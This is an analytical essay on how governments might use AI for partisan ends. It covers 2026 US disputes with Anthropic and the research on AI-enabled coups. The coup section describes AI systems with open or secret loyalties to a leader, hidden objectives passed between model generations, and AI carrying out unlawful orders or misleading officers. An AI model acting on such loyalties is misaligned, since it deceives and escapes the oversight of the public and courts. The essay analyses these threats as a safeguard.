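# Public ownership and separation of powers as safeguards against partisan use of AI by governments

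## What counts as partisan use of AI by a government, and who controls frontier AI now?

Partisan use of AI by a government means using AI systems under state control to keep a party or leader in office, or to harm their rivals. It differs from an elected government using AI to carry out an unpopular policy, such as cutting benefits or raising taxes, because it attacks opponents' ability to organise, argue and vote the government out.

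Two broad remedies dominate the debate. One is to change whether the public, private companies or some mixture of the two owns and develops AI. The other is to divide authority over its use among legislatures, courts, independent bodies and developers. Most of the current argument concerns the United States, where private companies build the strongest systems and the federal government gained considerable influence over them during 2026.

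### Where policy ends and partisanship begins

A tax agency might use software to read every return and flag those where the declared income falls well short of what banks and employers reported. That is ordinary enforcement, because the same test applies to everybody. Officials might instead give the software a list of the opposition's donors and have it search only their returns for mistakes. This would be partisan use even if every mistake it found was real, because the officials chose whom to search by their political allegiance.

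A similar distinction applies to persuasion. A ministry may release a chatbot under its own name to explain a new law to anyone who asks. It is partisan use if the ministry has the same model run thousands of fake accounts in close districts before an election, praising the law and the party that passed it, because the ministry is concealing its role and choosing its audience for their electoral value.

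Many cases fall in between. A tax agency might adopt a rule that targets a type of nonprofit group that mostly backs one party. A ministry might run clearly labelled adverts for a new benefit in marginal districts a month before polling day. Either could be honest administration. To tell, an outsider would need to know the selection rule, when officials adopted it and why, which are the facts a government can most easily withhold. The problem is worst in fields where only the state may act. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of proposals from the research group Forethought, identifies these as military force, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement. Much of the work in these fields is secret.

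People also disagree about who should draw the line. In July 2025 President Trump banned federal purchases of AI that "has been infused with partisan bias", the trade publication CIO Dive reported. The ban could be read as a safeguard against partisan use of AI, or as a way for the party in office to decide what counts as bias in the software that federal agencies buy. Forethought leans towards the first reading. It wants the requirement that government AI be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral to be refined and put into statute, though it concedes that current ways of measuring these qualities fall short. That problem seems more serious than Forethought allows, because if nobody can measure neutrality, whoever enforces the rule can apply it more or less as they like.

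### The basic terms

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A small number of developers build it, and what counts as frontier changes every few months as new models come out.

Separation of powers is the division of state authority among a legislature, an executive and courts, each able to block or expose the others. How much the legislature uses these powers depends heavily on who controls it. Under divided government, when a party other than the executive's controls at least one chamber of the legislature, legislators have a motive to look for misconduct. They mostly lack that motive when one party controls both branches, even though their formal powers are the same.

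An independent agency is a public body whose heads the executive cannot dismiss or direct at will. The usual protection is for-cause removal, a rule that an official can be dismissed only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) uses "independent" more loosely, to describe the division of the Commerce Department that tests new AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center has no protection from the executive. The government hired a director for it in April 2026 and fired him within days, and two former officials told the news agency that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think that closeness to the president could bring the center, which has a budget of $10 million a year,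 more prominence and money.

Public ownership means that the state owns all or part of an AI developer, or builds and runs its own AI systems. Even a non-voting stake of a few percent counts. Nationalization is the transfer of a company, or a controlling share of it, to the state. A public option is a publicly funded AI system that people can use alongside private ones, which remain legal.

Split development means that several independent developers, whether public, private or both, have frontier capability at the same time. The opposite is a single national project, in which one effort led or backed by the government replaces a country's competing developers.

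### Who builds it

A handful of private companies control frontier AI in the United States. The main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. On 29 September 2026, these companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*. Trump ordered executive agencies the same day to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though the legal definition did not change. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies are to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and that they aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The milestones in CNA's *US administration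 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) all concern how the companies control their models, not what a government agency does with a model after buying it.

These firms depend in turn on the companies that rent out computing power. When a dispute broke out in June 2026 over Fable 5, an Anthropic model, public reporting suggested Amazon's cloud division had alerted officials to the problem. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* takes this as a sign that cloud companies may become something like regulators, sharing control over a model's release with developers and government.

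China's leading developers are also mostly private or semi-private. The Chinese state has much more leverage over them, through model registration, data rules, cybersecurity reviews, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review argues that the state therefore has less need to seize them. An outright takeover might also drive away the researchers who make the companies valuable.

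Elsewhere, governments mostly pay for capacity. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists Indian subsidies for computing, European "AI factories" and Gulf sovereign wealth. He concludes that nationalization "has already begun", but he counts equity stakes, subsidies and export controls as part of it. The Cairo Review likewise describes "soft nationalization" as under way in the United States. This use of the word is so broad that it covers almost any serious dealing between a state and a company. No leading American developer has been nationalized in the ordinary sense of a transfer of control, though bills and offers made in 2026 would give the public a share.

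### What a government can already do to a private developer

The US government has considerable power over these companies without owning them.

The most ordinary power a government has over AI developers is procurement. An agency can attach conditions to what it buys or decline to buy, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about whose conditions would govern military use. Developers can see much less of what agencies do. Forethought notes that government contracts often require the company to retain no data, so a developer may have no record that would show an agency had misused its model.

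Export controls turned out to be much more abrupt. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about Mythos 5, a restricted system with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with added safeguards for general release. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, or it would face civil and criminal penalties. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic took both models offline for every customer that night, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) also reported, rather than try to sort its users by nationality.

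Lutnick's letter cited the export statutes but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and called the response disproportionate. The restriction was temporary. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

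The Defense Production Act of 1950 also gives US presidents emergency production powers. It lets them put the government's orders ahead of those of a company's other customers and demand information. President Biden relied on it in his order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). According to the Cairo Review, the order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the Act is still law. The Cairo Review expects policymakers to look to measures of this kind if a leading developer refuses them something they badly want.

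Security classification is the power most directly relevant to partisan use. A government can classify facts about a model and limit work on it to people with clearances. This keeps dangerous knowledge from foreign adversaries, but it can also keep the domestic opposition from learning what the government has. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was already framing model safety as a security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He cited the choice of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force".

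### Early access: Executive Order 14409

The newest power is access to models before their release. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The original draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, while companies pushed for 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). They ended up at 30. Section 3 has these terms:

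- Within 60 days, officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models.
- The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a system becomes a "covered frontier model".
- Developers may volunteer to have the government assess a model while it is still under development.
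- They may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select those partners.
- Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, who get it early so that they can fix weaknesses in critical systems, and not from its public release, as press reports often said. The government could therefore have a model more than a month before the general public or an opposition party does. Its access is subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality and use, which the order does not spell out. Congress and the courts have no part in the process. A closing provision states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer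 who suspected officials of misusing an unreleased model could not sue under the order.

The detailed framework is harder to judge because officials finalized it in August without disclosing its contents, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The White House still had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview given to big companies.

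The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers act as outside assessors and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, but the assessors look like a weaker check. They take no money from the developers they would assess, which addresses a worry about corporate influence, but they depend on Defense Department contracts, and federal agencies would keep the final decision.

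Early access is officially voluntary, but The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects it as a matter of course. Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence requirement on two models. This doesn't contradict the order legally, because the disclaimer covers only what Section 3 authorises and leaves export law unchanged. But a company will presumably have the licence requirement in mind when it decides whether to volunteer its next model.

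### Two remedies and the dilemma between them

Supporters of public ownership point out that a few unelected executives control a technology that courts, schools and armies may come to depend on. If the public owned a share of the companies, or had its own AI system, it could claim some of the profits and would depend less on those executives. But public ownership does not fully guard against partisan use, because the officials who act for the public usually answer to the party in office. Kalash makes a related point about regulation, that a state cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firm barriers between the roles.

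Separation of powers divides decisions about government AI among several institutions, regardless of who owns the systems. A legislature would set rules for how agencies buy and use AI, auditors would inspect the records, and courts would hear challenges. Forethought's version includes comprehensive logs of government AI use, automatic alerts to oversight bodies when a system behaves suspiciously, and protection for whistleblowers who go to Congress. It also favours law-following AI, which would refuse to break the law even when an official instructed it to. But each check works only if the people responsible for it have enough access, skill and will to use it, and Forethought says that legislatures often lack access and skill.

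Both remedies face the same dilemma. Restraining companies this large (Anthropic's latest valuation topped $900 billion) takes a strong institution, and the obvious candidate, the executive branch, is also the one best placed to use the technology against its rivals. Reactions to the June order were divided between these two concerns. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told reporters that voluntary frameworks fall short and that the government must be able "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that a government role in choosing trusted partners could lead to "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration".

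They are talking about much the same power. An official who can stop a dangerous release can also stop a release by a company the president dislikes, and outsiders may be unable to tell which has happened. The Fable 5 episode could be either. Amazon's reported warning points to a real security concern, but Anthropic had already clashed with the administration, and Lutnick's letter gave no reasons that might settle the matter. Even if spite played a part, this would not quite have been partisan use of AI, since officials were using the law against a developer rather than AI against a rival party. It would still have shown other developers that a conflict with the government can hurt them.

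Kalash proposes that the state own a share but remain a passive owner. A ring-fenced fund would hold the stake, with its votes capped or suspended, and independent regulators and courts would enforce the rules on content and safety. Nearly all of these safeguards divide authority, so his version of public ownership is only as safe as the courts and regulators that oversee it.

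## How could AI weaken the restraints on a governing party?

Courts, legislatures and regulators formally restrain a governing party, but it also faces practical restraints. It needs thousands of people to carry out its orders, and some may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Watching and prosecuting opponents takes staff and money. The opposition can usually hire advisers and buy advertising about as good as the government's.

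AI could loosen all of these limits. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains in detail how. It focuses mainly on a small group seizing power outright, but it also covers backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on their power. Backsliding is much closer to partisan use. The paper acknowledges that the main dangers it describes need AI far more advanced than existed when it was published in April 2025. Cheap surveillance is probably possible with much less advanced AI.

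### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

South Korea's martial-law crisis shows how much can depend on whether people carry out an order promptly. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a television address. The opposition held a majority in the National Assembly and had been blocking his programme. South Korean law requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law, but the requirement did not stop him. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the declaration, but several later testified that he only told them what he had decided. He notified nine others too late or not at all.

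The next check was the Assembly, which can demand an end to martial law, so Yoon tried to stop it from meeting. The Constitutional Court described how in its April 2025 verdict removing him from office, translated by the Korea Herald in *SPECIAL NOTE*. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Yoon told the army's special warfare commander to break down the doors and drag out everyone inside. He rang the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade. The defence minister told the military counterintelligence commander to locate 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders, in case he wanted them arrested. The commander then asked the civilian intelligence service to help find them.

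Yoon's plan failed less than six hours after he declared martial law. Some lawmakers climbed over a wall to get into the Assembly. Citizens and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances against the soldiers on live television (Regan, Seo and Bae, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, 2026). The lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave way. The court said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police were passive in carrying out their orders.

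The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, took an active part, and the same court later removed him for sending officers to keep lawmakers out, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025). In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection and his former defence minister to 30 years. Yoon has appealed, and EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that prosecutors want the death penalty.

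Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the decisive act for the February judges was sending the army to stop the Assembly from working. They did not treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself. The declaration needed armed people to carry it out, and enough of them were slow to do so.

AI played no part in any of this. Even with AI, the blockade would have needed soldiers, since robots cannot yet clear a crowd from a building. The search for 14 people, however, might have needed fewer officials. In 2024 one agency had to send a request to another, which gave an official in the second agency a chance to ask why. Software with access to phone and camera records might run the same search without a second official knowing.

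*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that security forces tie a government to its population in two ways. A government cannot treat the forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Units and individual soldiers can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both ties, and better surveillance might let the state break up protests before they grow. A state might end up depending on far fewer people without anyone intending it, because it automated its police to save money or its army to keep up with a foreign rival.

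They say something similar about tax. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil tend to answer less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. If AI companies came to supply most of a state's revenue in place of workers, a party in office would lose less by ignoring voters. This process is much slower than a president ordering troops into parliament, and harder to test.

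Human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, recalls earlier presidents who abused emergency powers between 1952 and 1980. Those presidents also had human soldiers. Won attributes the different result in 2024 to the growth of democracy since then, and thinks the Assembly's vote would have been impossible in the authoritarian years. Automation would remove the chance that soldiers refuse orders, a safeguard whose strength varies greatly between armies.

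A leader would need to automate only part of the army. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Other units stayed out. Coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers expect their comrades to stay loyal to the constitution, but that expectation would not deter an automated unit.

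Civilian officials can refuse as well. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out the order, and the third official in line did as Nixon asked. But the public could tell from the departures that something was badly wrong, and would not have had that warning if an AI system had simply processed the dismissal.

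There is a democratic case against giving officials too much discretion, because an elected government is entitled to have its lawful policies carried out, and officials who deliberately delay them are overruling the voters. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automation could also reduce petty corruption and improve public services. So it seems necessary to preserve only a fairly narrow form of discretion, the ability to refuse an unlawful order. An AI system could in principle refuse such orders, and might do so more consistently than South Korea's national police chief did, but only if its developers built it that way.

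### Open and secret loyalties

Davidson and colleagues worry that developers will build a singularly loyal AI workforce, one that openly obeys a single leader even against the law or the objections of other institutions. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will follow an illegal order.

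In another scenario, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the president goes ahead, and the courts, under pressure, allow it.

In both stories, the problem is hard to avoid because the head of state often does command the army, so a request for obedient machines sounds reasonable. It is also difficult to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI systems to have less context than human staff and to be easier to fool, so a leader might get them to carry out an unlawful order by giving them a false account of recent events.

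A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. The system appears to work normally for everyone else. A secret loyalty is more than a backdoor, which produces a few preset behaviours when someone enters the right input. A secretly loyal system would pursue that person's or group's interests even in situations nobody had planned for, as a human spy does.

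Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create an AI system with a hidden loyalty. The executive would first replace human researchers with AI systems that openly answer to the executive alone. Those systems would build a successor with a hidden loyalty, and no human engineers would be there to notice. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until a later system was running government offices or military equipment.

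Whoever controls an AI system could use it to hurt a governing party as easily as to help it. A company executive friendly to the party might have the system give the opposition subtly worse advice than it gives ministers. Officials who ran an AI project themselves could do the same without a friendly executive. But ministers who bought a system from a hostile company would be as vulnerable to bad advice as anyone else.

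Secret loyalties are also the more speculative of the two dangers. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to discover, and that adding it to a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult. In an experiment they describe, teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. A legislature that could only question a government's AI would have the same limited access as the unsuccessful team.

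### What it costs to watch people

Much weaker AI could make a difference to surveillance, because the main limit there has often been labour. Suppose that a million people each send 100 messages a day, and that each message is 50 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The total is

1,000,000 × 100 × 50 = 5 billion tokens a day.

At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, a model could read a day's 100 million messages for about $10,000, or one cent per person. Human readers would need 100,000 hours if each got through 1,000 messages an hour, at under four seconds per message. That would take 12,500 people working eight-hour shifts and cost $2 million a day at $20 an hour.

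Prices vary widely between models, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the price. At $20 per million tokens, the daily bill would be $100,000, still a twentieth of the wages.

The sum leaves out photographs and voice calls, the instructions sent to the model with each batch of messages, and the model's replies. The government also has to get hold of the messages, which may take a court order, a cooperative phone company or a way around encryption.

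Checking the model's mistakes could cost more than having it read the messages. If it wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would raise 100,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would keep about 2,100 investigators busy. A government that cared about accuracy would have to pay for these investigators, but it might skip the checks if it mainly wanted to frighten its opponents.

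Besides having to be paid, each of the 12,500 readers would know what the government was looking for, and any of them could tell a reporter. The automated version might need only a small technical team, leaving fewer people who could do so.

AI could also make selective prosecution easier. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. A tax agency cannot examine every line of every return, and a city cannot inspect every building for every breach of its code. With cheap AI labour, officials could enforce every rule against people they disliked and leave everyone else alone. Every charge might be accurate, which would make it hard for a defendant to show that the selection was political. The government would still need prosecutors to bring the cases and courts to hear them, so the immediate effect might be on people who cannot afford a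 defence.

There is some evidence from China that surveillance technology reduces protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of local unrest in the 2010s with local governments' contracts for facial-recognition software, and found that governments bought more of the software after unrest. To test whether the software worked, the study looked at weather conditions that make protests more likely. Those conditions led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more of the software. The companies that won the contracts also produced more new software afterwards, for commercial customers as well as for the state.

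That is good evidence for China in those years, though it concerns cameras rather than language models, in a country where courts do little to restrain the police. It also shows only a reduction in protest. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

Elected governments have also taken an interest in facial recognition. In March 2025 Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. The Budapest march went ahead in June with a very large crowd, and police later said they would not penalise those who took part. This is a borderline case of partisan use, because Fidesz was acting against a cause it opposed and not directly against a rival party. The law alone is not evidence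 that police used facial recognition to identify any marchers.

### Cheap persuasion

Governments have never had enough people to argue with every voter individually. AI removes that limit, and experiments suggest that the arguments would have some effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 19 language models, covering 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

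Changing opinions in an experiment is much easier than winning an election. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas most voters can end the conversation or ignore it. A change of opinion on one issue may also fade, or make no difference to how somebody votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 49 field experiments on campaigning in the United States. Its best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Those campaigns used leaflets, adverts and canvassers, so the result does not settle what a tireless, well-informed chatbot could do, but it is a reason to doubt that laboratory results would translate directly into votes.

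The opposition can use chatbots too, and if both sides have similar models, much of the effect may cancel out, as it does with advertising. A governing party would gain more where it had something its rivals lacked, such as official data on who receives which benefits, or an official channel that people have to use. A claimant who has to ask a benefits chatbot about a payment can't avoid a political message in the reply as easily as a viewer can turn off a party broadcast.

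Studying elections may also miss the risk of a coup. Davidson and colleagues observe that coups often succeed because people come to believe that they cannot fail. In one of their scenarios, most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack into it and have it tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and is already over, whereas in Seoul anyone with a television could see that the outcome was still open. The plotters would only need to mislead a few hundred people for a few hours, and average effects on voters provide almost no evidence about whether they could.

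### Insiders with better AI than everyone else

Powerful AI threatens the opposition less if the opposition has it too. A party that suspected the tax agency of targeting its donors could use a model to look for the pattern, just as officials might have used one to choose the targets. This is why Davidson and colleagues emphasize exclusive access, where a few people can use far stronger AI than is available to anyone who could check them.

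Developers already have a small lead over the public, because they use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic, for instance, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. A gap of a few months matters more when progress is fast. Davidson estimates a 40% chance of an extreme case in which better software alone would bring the equivalent of three years of progress at recent rates in the first four months after AI takes over AI research completely. At an even pace, that is nine months of progress every month.

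Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, allows developers to give the US government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A 30-day lead is probably a modest advantage now. At the pace Davidson estimates, the same lead would put officials nine months ahead of those partners, and further ahead of an opposition party that had to wait for the public release.

Access could narrow inside an organisation as well. Companies are likely to restrict access to a model that can hack into networks or design weapons, even among their own staff. Chief executives and heads of state are well placed to demand an exemption on grounds of productivity or national security. If AI also replaces the researchers, fewer people will know what the newest model can do. Replacing several competing companies with one government-led project would narrow access further.

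Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) concluded in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies and governments appeared to have no oversight of AI that developers use only internally. They reviewed more than 20 US and EU laws and proposals. In most of them, regulators could read "deploy" broadly enough to include internal use, which might let them oversee it without new legislation. Stix and colleagues also want companies to limit who may use their strongest internal systems, and to tell selected staff and government agencies what those systems can do.

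Telling government agencies about a powerful unreleased AI model would help against a rogue executive at the company that built it, but could make matters worse if the danger came from the party in office. An agency that answered to the president would learn about the model, while the legislature and the opposition might hear nothing. Disclosing the model to both parties in the legislature at the same time would be a safeguard.

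Davidson and colleagues imagine how a leader might use such an advantage. In their scenario, the leader centralises frontier AI under a new agency and keeps the best systems for personal use. The party wins landslides with carefully targeted messages. The leader monitors the population and brings selective lawsuits against opponents, then launches a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, and a lot would have to go right for the leader at every stage.

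A government could plausibly create a false pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut former South Korean president Yoon's prison sentence from 30 years to 23 in a case over drone flights into Pyongyang in October 2024, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Prosecutors said he had ordered the flights to provoke North Korea and create an excuse for martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the rubbish-filled balloons North Korea had been sending south.

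Yoon did all this without AI. East Germany's secret police watched about 16 million people with index cards, informers and some 90,000 full-time staff. A party that controls the police and the tax office already has most of the tools it needs to harm its rivals, and fear of losing the next election or going to prison may be its main restraint.

But Yoon needed a lot of help. The same appeals court sentenced his former defence minister to 23 years in prison and the former counterintelligence commander to ten. Members of his cabinet testified about the meeting before the declaration. One of the drones crashed, which prosecutors say exposed classified information about military operations. A leader with exclusive access to capable AI might be able to stage a cyberattack with far fewer accomplices, leaving fewer witnesses for a court to call.

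## Can a private AI developer refuse a government?

A private AI developer in the United States can refuse a government's terms, but refusing may seriously harm the company, and the government may get what it wanted from another developer. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Two federal courts have since disagreed about what the government could do in response to Anthropic's refusal.

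### The contract and the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a national security version with looser rules than the commercial one. Officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person approving the target. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

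The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

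On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created mainly for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that the department can't do without it.

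Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

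### Why a California judge found retaliation

Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and one of the two designations. Her *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (2026) took no position on whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Everyone agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another supplier, but Lin objected to the measures that went further. Trump's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from designing its website with Claude, and Hegseth's boycott would have shut out a defence contractor for running a customer service chatbot on Claude.

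Lin made her final ruling on 27 August. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win if it proved that it would have done the same without the speech.

The government argued that it would have penalized Anthropic even without the company's public statements, because Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's trust by refusing a contract term. Lin was unconvinced, because Anthropic had insisted on the same limits for two years while officials praised its work. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement, in posts that attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and called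 it "radical left". The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a draft contract. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government's lawyers produced no evidence that it could. When Lin asked the government's counsel whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, counsel would not answer yes or no.

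Lin found that the government had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond, and that Hegseth had broken the law he relied on. That law required him to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to explain to congressional committees what the risk was. He wrote to the committees, but nothing in the record showed which alternatives he had considered.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. The ruling rests instead on the company's rights to free speech and due process, and on limits Congress had set by statute. A developer that refused the same demand privately and never criticised the government could still rely on the statutes, but would have a much weaker claim of retaliation.

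### Why the appeals court deferred

Anthropic was less successful in Washington, where it challenged Hegseth's second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April three judges refused the company's request to suspend the designation while the case continued.

In their order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit judges compared the harm each side would suffer while the case continued, without deciding whether the designation was lawful. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but they considered the risk "relatively contained". Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers, and there were signs that the publicity had won the company new ones. The judges also found that Anthropic had not shown that the case was stopping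 it from speaking.

The judges gave much more weight to the war with Iran, which the United States had started at the end of February. Suspending the designation would have made the military keep "an unwanted vendor" of critical software during the conflict. They were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI in wartime or to override its judgement on national security.

The court applied the test for emergency relief in the ordinary way, and forcing software on an army that distrusts it might well do harm. But the decision leaves a developer with little protection when the developer may need it most. A government is likely to demand the widest use of AI during a war or an emergency, when judges are also least willing to step in quickly. By the time the same court ruled on the merits, on 25 September, the Pentagon was five days from its own deadline for ending all Anthropic-related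 work, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

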